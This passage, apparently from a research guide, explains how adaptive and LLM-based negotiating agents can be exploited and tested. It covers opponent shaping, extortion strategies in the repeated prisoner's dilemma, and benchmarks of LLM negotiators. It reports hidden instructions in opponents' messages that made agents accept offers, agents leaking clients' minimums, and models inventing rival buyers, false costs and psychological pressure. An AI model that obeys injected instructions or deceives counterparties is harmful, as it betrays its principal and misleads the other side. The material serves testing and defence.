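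In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2, M-FOS averaged −0.71 against a learner that could see M-FOS's next strategy and work out a near-best reply. M-FOS achieved this score by not always returning the learner's cooperation, but returning it often enough that cooperating was still worthwhile for the learner.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to language models. They trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, to play repeated games. One copy, the learner, updated after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its moves affected the learner's later behaviour. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

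| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper held the learner far below its security level of 1, the payoff it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. This resembles a single slow cycle of pumping. In stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, shaping helped the learner as much as the shaper.

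The effect was large and consistent across five training runs, but it comes from one small model that chose between two actions by printing a single token. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test larger models or let the agents talk to each other.

A deployed agent with frozen parameters can still be exploited if it adapts to what happens during a negotiation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a wide range of simple strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, until they could work out an unfamiliar opponent's strategy within a 100-round game and adapt to it. The researchers then froze one agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the frozen one adapted during play, and took the larger share of the payoff. Two agents trained in this way moved towards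 cooperation when they went on learning against each other.

Shapers also need less information about their targets than they once did. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, built a system called DUOS that observes only its own payoffs and both sides' moves. They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma against a simple learner that adjusts its strategy after each 20-round match as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. Both sides started by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent, so in at least three quarters of rounds DUOS defected while the learner cooperated.

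Lee and colleagues also replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match onward, and this time the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The learner had therefore been responding to the way DUOS kept changing its strategy, not only to the final strategy. The same check would be useful for a bargaining agent. If the agent does much worse against an adapting opponent than against one that plays the same final strategy throughout, the opponent is probably exploiting how the agent learns.

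In Coin Game, a more complex game played on a grid, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and showed no sign of shaping. None of these studies tested a shaper against a satisficing agent, although WoLF-PHC's success suggests that the shaper would not need to be very sophisticated to succeed.

As a defence, Lee and colleagues also repeatedly trained opponents to exploit the current version of DUOS, then trained DUOS further against a mixture that included those opponents. In matching pennies, this cut their measure of DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. A designer could train a bargaining agent in the same way, but would still need to test the finished version against new opponents trained to exploit it.

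## Testing the agent against extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An opponent can steer a learner without changing its own strategy. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that tie the two players' payoffs together, whatever the other player does. Among these, extortion strategies give their user a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. If the other player learns to raise its own payoff, it raises the extortioner's by even more.

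Most research on extortion uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection (instead of the 2 in earlier examples). A lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player's security level is then 1, and its fair share is 3.

### How the strategy ties the payoffs together

Press and Dyson's strategies depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. They called the whole family *zero-determinant* strategies, after the algebra they used to find it. An extortion strategy sets the four probabilities so that, over a long game,

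extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (victim's payoff − 1).

The table shows one strategy with an *extortion factor*, χ, of 3. "Change" is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Gains are payoffs minus 1.

| Last round (extortioner, victim) | Payoffs | Chance extortioner cooperates next | Change | 3 × victim's gain − extortioner's gain |
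|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 9/13 | −4/13 | 4 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0 | −13/13 | 13 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7/13 | +7/13 | −7 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's average chance of cooperating has to match the share of rounds in which it cooperates. The last column is −13 times the change in every row, so it averages zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore exactly three times the victim's. This holds however the victim plays, so a cleverer victim, or one with a longer memory, can affect the total gain but not the ratio.

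If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73, compared with 3 each under mutual cooperation. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for any χ. With these payoffs, they are 1 + 10/(3χ + 2) for the victim and 1 + 10χ/(3χ + 2) for the extortioner. At χ = 10, the victim gets 1.31, which is still above its security level.

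### Why a learner is led to comply

Suppose the victim cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds, and χ is again 3.

| Victim's cooperation rate | Victim's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Against an extortioner, the agent's payoff rises whenever it cooperates more. A learner that tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its average payoff will therefore end up cooperating in every round. An opponent who holds out until the agent lowers its threshold gives it nothing before then, but an extortioner rewards each concession. Conceding is the right choice as long as the extortioner's strategy stays the same, but the learner doesn't account for the possibility that the opponent chose that strategy because it expected a learner to comply.

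The reward for cooperating with an extortioner comes a round late, so a learner that looks only one round ahead misses it. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) gives the player's expected payoff from each move in the next round. After mutual cooperation, it is 2.08 for cooperating again and 3.77 for defecting. After mutual defection, it is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting looks better in both cases, but the extortioner always defects in the round after a defection. The learner therefore ends up in permanent mutual defection, where each side gets 1 per round.

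No published experiment seems to have tested the satisficing agent against an extortioner, but its average payoff is easy to calculate from the 2003 rule. While its threshold is between 1 and 3, the agent can't settle on either action, because cooperating sometimes yields 0 and repeated defection yields 1. With χ = 3, it averages 1.58 a round and the extortioner averages 2.74. If λ is 0.99, the threshold stays fairly close to 1.58 and this pattern can last a very long time. If λ is 0.9, seven rounds with payoffs alternating between 0 and 1 lower the threshold from 1.58 to 0.98. If both players defect in the next round, the agent's payoff of 1 is above its threshold, so it keeps defecting, and the extortioner does too.

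In both cases, the extortioner earns less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Extorting this agent is therefore a mistake for an opponent who wants the highest payoff, although the agent loses more than the opponent does.

### How people respond to extortion

Two research groups have had people play against computer programs that used these strategies, with apparently contradictory results. Both groups compared extortion with *generous* strategies, whose baseline is the payoff from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. If the players get less than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 each, the strongest generous strategy tested takes three quarters of the combined shortfall. Full cooperation is the best reply to both types, and the incentive to cooperate is similar. Moving from never cooperating to always cooperating raises a person's payoff by 0.91 a round against the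 χ = 3 extortioner and by 0.77 against the strongest generous program.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, earning 10 euro cents per point. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. They cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against generous ones. As a result, the extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

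Students lost money by resisting extortion. Each drop of 10 percentage points in a student's cooperation rate cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Slow learning alone can't easily explain the difference, since both kinds of program were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

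In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that people would behave differently if they had longer to learn and knew that their opponent was a program. They tested the same two strong strategies on 256 students in China, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew this about their opponent. An earlier version of the paper, the preprint by Xu and colleagues, covered 64 participants in the two 500-round conditions where participants knew they were playing a program.

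| Experiment | Rounds | Told the opponent was a program? | Which program earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | 60 | no | generous | no significant trend |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | no | generous | no significant trend |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | yes | no significant difference | no significant trend |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | no | generous | fell |
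| Wang and colleagues | 500 | yes | extortionate | rose |

In the last condition, the extortioner averaged 2.94 a round over the whole game, while the people facing it averaged 1.70. The generous program averaged 2.26, and the people facing it averaged 2.75. People's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

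Higher pay probably doesn't explain why people complied. Participants in the preprint earned about 50 yuan on average, including 5 for turning up. That is roughly 0.04 yuan a point, which is well under one euro cent and far less than the German students received. Refusing may have been easier when 60 rounds were worth several euros in total, but neither study varied the pay, so this is a guess.

The results suggest that people need both time and a reason not to treat extortion as an insult before they will cooperate with an extortioner. When people might have thought they were playing a person, more time didn't help the extortioner, since their cooperation fell over 500 rounds. Telling people they were playing a program, without giving them more time, removed the generous program's advantage but didn't put the extortioner ahead. Informed players in the long game cooperated 61 per cent of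 the time even after the extortioner had just defected. In the German experiment, the corresponding figure for all four programs together was 22 per cent.

It's less clear why the information mattered. People may demand less fairness from a machine. The informed group may also have thought punishing it was pointless, because Wang and colleagues told them they faced a "fixed computer program". The other group heard only of a "fixed opponent", which they could have taken to mean the same person throughout. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human known to use a fixed strategy.

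The informed 500-round condition is probably the closest comparison for an automated negotiator. A program that maximizes its own payoff has no equivalent of feeling insulted unless a designer builds one in, and it can easily play thousands of rounds.

People also try to extort each other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that they succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down when players attempted extortion. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) found that unequal power also helps extortioners. Players in a stronger position earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they didn't, while the partners of extortioners earned 16.1 cents.

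### Unbending strategies

Press and Dyson considered a fixed extortioner and a victim who learns. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead fixed the victim's strategy and let the extortioner choose χ to maximize its own payoff. They call the victim's strategy *unbending* if the extortioner always earns less by raising χ. The extortioner's best choice against an unbending strategy is χ = 1, which gives both players the same payoff.

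Many different sets of probabilities enforce the same χ. In the first table, for example, replacing 13 with a larger number in every change gives a less reactive strategy with the same ratio. The second condition in the formal definition is that both players' payoffs against an unbending strategy are the same for all these versions, so the extortioner can't gain by switching between them.

One unbending strategy is the *PSO Gambler*, which researchers had already tuned for high scores with the particle swarm optimization algorithm. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects after it has defected against a cooperator. It cooperates with a probability of about 52 per cent if it cooperated and the other player defected, and about 12 per cent after mutual defection.

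The next table compares it with a victim who always cooperates. The PSO Gambler's results for χ = 2 match those Chen and Fu report, and the rest follow from the same probabilities.

| χ | Extortioner facing full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extortioner facing PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
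| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

An extortioner always gains from greed against the full cooperator, but against the PSO Gambler even χ = 1.5 earns it 0.86 less per round than an equal split would. A greedier extortioner defects more often after mutual cooperation, and the PSO Gambler is slow to return to cooperation once both have defected. With χ = 3, both players defect in about 65 per cent of rounds.

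The PSO Gambler also holds up against opponents that aren't extortioners. Calculating the best reply to its four probabilities shows that no strategy can average more than 3 points a round against it over a long game. The best reply is to cooperate, so a patient opponent who finds it will also earn the agent 3 points a round.

The strong generous strategy from the experiments is also unbending, but it is a weaker deterrent. An extortioner with χ = 3 gets 2.5 against it, and the generous player gets 1.5. The designer can therefore choose between a strategy that punishes extortion more heavily and one that loses less while the extortion continues.

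A fixed threshold isn't enough to make an agent unbending. *Win-stay, lose-shift* is a satisficing strategy that repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. With these payoffs, an extortioner playing against it earns slightly more than 2 a round if χ is just above 1 and 2.36 if χ is 3, so a greedier extortioner earns more. Chen and Fu found that win-stay, lose-shift becomes unbending only in harsher games, where the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator add up to less than the two players' total from mutual defection.

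*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament between 204 strategies, with matches of 2,000 rounds. An extortioner with χ = 2 won 85 per cent of its matches but averaged only 1.82 points a round, which put it in 200th place. The PSO Gambler won 21 per cent, averaged 2.91 and came fourth. Many of the extortioner's wins were narrow, in matches where both sides mostly defected.

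### When the extortioner doesn't learn

An unbending strategy works by making extortion unprofitable, so it helps only if the opponent notices and responds. Against an opponent who keeps χ at 3 forever, the PSO Gambler gets 1.30 a round instead of the 1.91 it would get by complying. At δ = 0.99, this loss of 0.61 a round is worthwhile if the opponent switches to full cooperation within about 100 rounds.

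An opponent may also care about outscoring the agent, not only about its own total. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, studied people who received a bonus for outdoing their partners. Punishment didn't make these extortioners relent, and according to Chen and Fu, some partners eventually gave up punishing them. A company that rewards its negotiating agent for beating the other side could create the same problem.

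An opponent that tries to maximise its payoff may still not find the highest one. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, analysed learners that improve their strategies in small steps. One of their examples can be worked out for a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4. The learner never cooperates after a defection and adjusts only its probability of cooperating after a cooperation. Against one particular unbending strategy, it moves towards full cooperation if this probability starts above 1/7. If the probability starts below 1/7, each small improvement moves the learner towards permanent defection, where it gets 2.22 a round instead of the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

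The agent must resist the incentive to comply. If it starts as a PSO Gambler but keeps adjusting its probabilities to raise its own payoff, a fixed extortioner can lead it towards full cooperation like any other learner. Chen and Fu also simulated games in which both sides learn, and they report that unbending players could still bring about fair cooperation, even when they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. A designer who wants the agent to learn could therefore keep its response to defection fixed and let it adjust other parts of its behaviour.

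An unbending agent isn't necessarily secure, either. Against an opponent who always defects, the PSO Gambler still cooperates in about 20 per cent of rounds and averages a payoff of 0.80, below its security level of 1. The opponent earns only 1.81, so always defecting is a poor strategy for anyone who wants a high payoff, but it would suit an opponent who only wants to hurt the agent.

To use an unbending strategy only against extortioners, an agent must be able to recognize them. Knight and colleagues estimate an opponent's four cooperation probabilities from the record of play and measure how far they are from the nearest extortion strategy. With the standard payoffs, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, and its other three probabilities must satisfy an exact equation. Short records make this hard to check. In a 20-round example, an extortioner whose true probabilities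 were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 had estimated probabilities of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which don't fit the equation.

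## Testing a negotiator built on a language model

Companies have begun to let language models buy and sell for them. Such a model has no stored α or λ that a designer could read or set, but it accepts some offers and refuses others as if it had a threshold. A tester can estimate that threshold from the model's decisions.

### Inferring the threshold

The basic method is to put the model in the same negotiation many times, change only the offer, and record how often it accepts. Repeats are necessary because a model's replies vary from run to run. The estimated threshold is the offer that the model accepts half the time. To see whether it falls, the tester runs the same offers again in a conversation that already contains a series of refusals. These are invented results for the divide-10 game:

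| Offer | Accepted in the first round | Accepted after ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% |

Linear interpolation between neighbouring offers puts the threshold at about 4.33 in the first round and 3.75 after ten refusals. If the model followed the satisficing rule, its λ would be about 0.986, and it would probably accept an offer of 2 after about 54 refusals. The tester should check this prediction directly, because a model might instead have a firm minimum, or give in suddenly when few rounds remain. Small differences in acceptance rates mean little, because with 200 runs per offer the standard error of a rate near 50 per cent is about 3.5 percentage points.

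The tester can then vary the opponent's opening demand, the model's stated alternative and the number of rounds, one at a time. A real outside buyer should raise the model's threshold. An opening demand shouldn't change it unless the demand contains true information about what is possible. If the threshold falls when the opponent merely mentions another partner, the model is giving weight to a claim it can't verify.

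*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is a good template for changing one thing at a time. Its benchmark has 252 situations, such as a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle, each in seven versions that differ only in the other side's tactics. In four of the versions, a scripted opponent concedes on exactly the same schedule as a cooperative one and changes only what it says, so any difference in the result must come from the words.

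A model's statements about a negotiation can be a poor guide to its behavior, so asking for its minimum would be quicker than testing it but may give the wrong figure.

### Opening prices

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce found a gap of this kind. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each copy had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both copies a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

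The informed models understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were correct. But the information did little to help the side that had it. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, sellers averaged 0.446 when neither side had a list and 0.402 when only the seller had one, while buyers rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who conceded on the vehicle model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

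In 123 negotiations over the same type of car, the final price correlated only weakly with how much either side cared about price, but strongly with the first price that anyone proposed. Anchoring on opening offers would produce this pattern, but the agents chose their own opening prices, so the correlation doesn't prove that the opening caused the result. A tester can settle this by having a scripted opponent open at random prices. If raising the opening by $10,000 raises the average final price by $4,000, the final price moves by 40 per cent of the change in the opening.

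### Contracts that lose money

A designer can give a language model an explicit minimum in its instructions. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether models keep to such a minimum. Their study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller and a buyer bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Liang and Xu told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money.

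The results below come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played a copy of itself.

| Tier | Models | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

The baseline rate varied widely by model. It was 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons step by step before answering, but only 2.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does. Most of the losses came from errors about revenue. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to sell at 60 each, and demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Some stock will sometimes go unsold, so the buyer sells about 36 units on average and takes in about 2,160. A payment of 2,250 then loses about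 90 on average, although multiplying 40 by 60 suggests a profit of 150.

An agent that refuses every loss is guaranteed only its security level, which is 0 here, not a fair share. In 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies, Qwen3-Max as seller kept 33.6 per cent of the gains against GPT-5.2 and 21 per cent against Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains, and Qwen3-Max tended to answer with its costs plus a margin. Qwen3-Max also accounted for all three loss-making contracts.

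Liang and Xu compare the models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from what the other side does. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They also divided the gains more evenly than in equilibrium. Liang and Xu gave each agent both sides' discount factors. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40 per cent of the gains, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When these were reversed, the buyer got 71 per cent, compared with 91.

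This pull towards an even split looks like a fairness reference point, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included references to fair splits. The pull partly protects an impatient agent. But the stated discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in shares, so an opponent could probably gain by convincing an agent that delay will sharply reduce the value of its share. Liang and Xu didn't test false or hidden discount factors.

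*Who Should Know What?* (2026) provides some evidence of the same weakness in Anthropic's Sonnet. It reports that the model tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, even though it had access to its own value or cost.

### Taking the first adequate offer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market and shows how soon agents stop looking for a better offer. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one proposal. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer values a suitable order at twice its average price, so an order that averages $15 is worth $30 to the customer, and buying it for $12 yields a gain of $18.

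Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned many more, but Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them. More search results left customers worse off, with the smallest decline for those using GPT-4o. The paper reports that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

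This differs slightly from having a threshold, since a satisficing agent would still refuse a first offer that was too low. A tester could separate the two by keeping a proposal first and lowering its quality until the model starts looking elsewhere. The models, which also included GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now.

Sellers show a similar tendency. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a seller negotiate with several buyers at once, with too few messages to bargain fully with each. General-purpose frontier models tended to concentrate on whoever bid highest early on. Suppose three buyers open at 80, 70 and 60, but their hidden budgets are 90, 100 and 150. A seller that pursues the first buyer can get at most 90, while asking the third a few more questions could lead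 to a much better price. An opponent can exploit such a seller without wearing it down, by bidding slightly more than the others at the start and then refusing to move.

### False deadlines and other pressure

Liu's benchmark is the most direct test of pressure tactics. A scripted opponent negotiates for up to ten turns with an agent that has written instructions about what to accept. The opponent may start with a low offer and concede slowly, or bluff that an offer is final. In negotiations between private individuals, it improves that "final offer" after two firm refusals. It may also set a false deadline on an offer that keeps getting better, or invent a law or policy that supposedly prevents it from paying more.

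Liu tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026. An agent succeeded if it reached a deal within its client's limits when one was possible, walked away when none was, and didn't exceed its authority or reveal confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. On average, the most effective form of pressure was an instruction hidden in the opponent's message, such as an order to accept the offer, ahead of false deadlines and invented policies. Depending on the model, agents followed these instructions in 5 to 57 per cent of cases. For nine of the 17 models, though, another tactic did more damage.

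The agents also told the opponent their client's minimum, in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations depending on the model. Liu tested the effect of this with a simple rule-based agent. It captured 70 per cent of the possible gain above its limit when it kept the limit secret, but none when one added sentence revealed it. If the client's minimum is $400 and the best possible deal is $500, the client would get $470 in the first case and $400 in the second. Liu's opponent is harsher than many real ones because it always exploits what it learns, but an adversary would do the same. Once told the minimum, the adversary also wouldn't need many rounds of low offers to find out what the agent will accept.

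The models in these results used little or no step-by-step reasoning. They might do better with it switched on, because the supply-chain results suggest that reasoning matters a great deal.

Models also use pressure tactics without being told to. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented outside alternatives, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often. In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?*, a seller with a cost of 22.4 received three offers above that cost but claimed it would lose money. The buyer then repeated the false claim in its explanation. "Final offers" appeared in 17 of 30 negotiations when the agents had full information and in 5 of 30 when they had only rough information. Neither study measures how often false claims lead to a worse deal.

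### Memory between negotiations

A language model that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones can't lower its standard from one to the next, so an opponent has to do all its damage in a single conversation. Companies may still want their agents to remember past partners. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents a limited memory of this kind and put a saboteur among them.

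Five parties negotiated 20 different projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could always find a deal that exceeded their minimums and pass it without the saboteur. After each project, every agent scored how much it trusted the others. Only these scores carried over to the next project.

The agents were good at finding the saboteur. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties were tough bargainers, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth project, depending on the scoring method. But having the scores didn't significantly raise the share of projects that ended in a deal. Without scores, that share was 47 per cent for Gemini and 41.5 per cent for Grok in the main setting.

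The agents' written reasoning helps explain this. Honest agents often held out for more even when an offer already beat their minimum, and one honest refusal was enough to block a deal that the saboteur also opposed. Some agents correctly predicted that the saboteur would vote no but wrongly concluded that the deal would fail regardless of their own vote.

Explicit advice on how to use the scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores. To check that the advice caused the increase, the researchers gave Grok the scores it had formed without advice and added the advice only when it voted and made proposals. With one tough bargainer instead of two, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Gemini benefited much less, although its trust scores were generally more accurate than Grok's.

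The saboteur wanted no deal at all, so the experiment doesn't show whether an exploiter who wants a lopsided deal would succeed. Such an exploiter could remain trusted by behaving well just often enough, much as in pumping. Two of the three scoring methods use the same kind of update as the satisficing threshold, with λ = 0.7. If trust starts at 0.5 and the opponent earns a rating of 0.1 in each of five negotiations, trust falls to about 0.17. Two negotiations rated 0.9 then bring it back to 0.54.

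Memory can also help an agent. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), an agent negotiated for countries in a simulated trading system and updated its notes on strategy and its opponents after seeing how each deal turned out. Over 20 episodes, its final economic score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version without these updates reached 65.2. No adversary tried to corrupt the notes, and there were only three runs, which is too few to say much about how reliable the gain is.

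The evidence on each tactic is uneven:

| Tactic | Tested on language models | Inferred from older learners |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme opening price | Correlation with the final price in Qwen3-235B (Cosentino and colleagues) | People's standards shift with the offers they see |
| False deadline, invented policy | 17 open-weight models, up to ten turns (Liu) | None |
| False scarcity or rival buyers | Models invent alternatives (*LLM Rationalis?*), but their effect is unmeasured | False claims move a formal fairness standard |
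| Low offers within one negotiation | 17 open-weight models, up to ten turns (Liu) | None |
| Low offers over many negotiations | Not in these studies | The threshold falls until the agent accepts |
| Alternating good and bad treatment | One small model that kept training, in the opponent-shaping experiment described earlier | Pumping can push an agent below its security level |
| Corrupting the agent's memory | Not in these studies; Sarker and colleagues tested sabotage | Remembered payoffs lower the reference point |

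The fifth row is the most important gap for this type of agent. A tester can fill it by letting the model keep notes, making the same low offer in 50 or 100 consecutive negotiations, and re-estimating the threshold after every ten negotiations.

### Whether prompts, limits and training help

An instruction to refuse losses worked almost perfectly for the flagship models in the supply-chain study but often failed for the weakest ones. Sarker and colleagues found that a model's reliability can also depend on whether reasoning is enabled. Each party had a private minimum, and Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning never accepted less. Without reasoning, 45.9 per cent of its deals left a party below its minimum. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the figures were 14.7 per cent with reasoning and 67.8 per cent without. Agreement rates were higher without reasoning, at 66.5 against 41.5 per cent for Grok, so a test that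 measured only agreement rates would favour the worse negotiator.

More elaborate prompts have had mixed results. Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. Liu tried a prompt and a coded check on one model, and neither substantially raised its success rate. A coded check can stop the agent from accepting too little, but it can't find a better deal.

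Telling the model to be patient is another option. Liang and Xu varied the discount factor in one side's prompt while keeping the principal's true discount factor fixed. When the true factor was 0.9, prompting sellers with 0.9 gave the best average result for all nine models. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower figure, and GPT-5-mini earned 234 more units with 0.7. The buyer results are the opposite of what the waiting calculation for satisficing agents would suggest, so a designer can't assume that a more patient prompt always helps. The gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

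Fixed message formats mainly improve reliability. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two small Llama models divide 100 units each of two goods, with each side valuing a different good more. Splitting both goods evenly captures 75 per cent of the possible value, and the models' unstructured deals averaged 75 to 76 per cent. A fixed format with automatic checks raised this to 78 per cent for one model and 83 per cent for the other, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The study ran only 30 trials per condition on small models, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

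Liu and colleagues changed the model itself through reinforcement training, rewarding a seller for the profit on each deal and penalizing it for going below its cost. The seller learned to open with higher prices and to question several buyers before committing to one. It earned substantially more than the frontier models, including against buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets. This is the most promising of these results, although the buyers weren't learning to exploit the seller.

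Rewarding an agent only for profit can also be dangerous. *EvoEmo* (2025) used an evolutionary method to select seller agents for the price they obtained, and the agents drifted towards psychological pressure and mild deception. A designer who trains an agent this way would need to penalize false statements as well as losses. An opponent's designer may not do so, so the test set should include sellers and buyers trained only to get the best price.

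## Guaranteeing the agent a minimum payoff

Prompts and training can make an agent harder to exploit, but neither guarantees anything against an untested opponent. Some learning algorithms provably keep the agent's long-run average payoff from falling noticeably below its security level, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is more useful when the security level is higher, but in the divide-10 game that level is 0.

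### SALT

The secure variant that Crandall and Goodrich designed in response to pumping is called SALT ("S-algorithm with Learned Trembles"). It resets its threshold from time to time and keeps a record of how well each reset paid. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays at random for a while to estimate its highest possible payoff, its security level and the safe action that guarantees that level. Its threshold starts just above the highest payoff.
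2. It then follows the usual satisficing rule, with a small chance of a reset in every round. Resets are more likely when the record suggests that one would beat the current threshold, and they become rarer as the game goes on.
3. At each reset, the agent records its average payoff since the last one, along with the threshold value it had chosen then. It uses these records to estimate how well similar values would do.
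4. It picks a new value, either near the security level or somewhere between the current threshold and the highest payoff. Early choices are almost random, but later ones nearly always go to the value with the best record.
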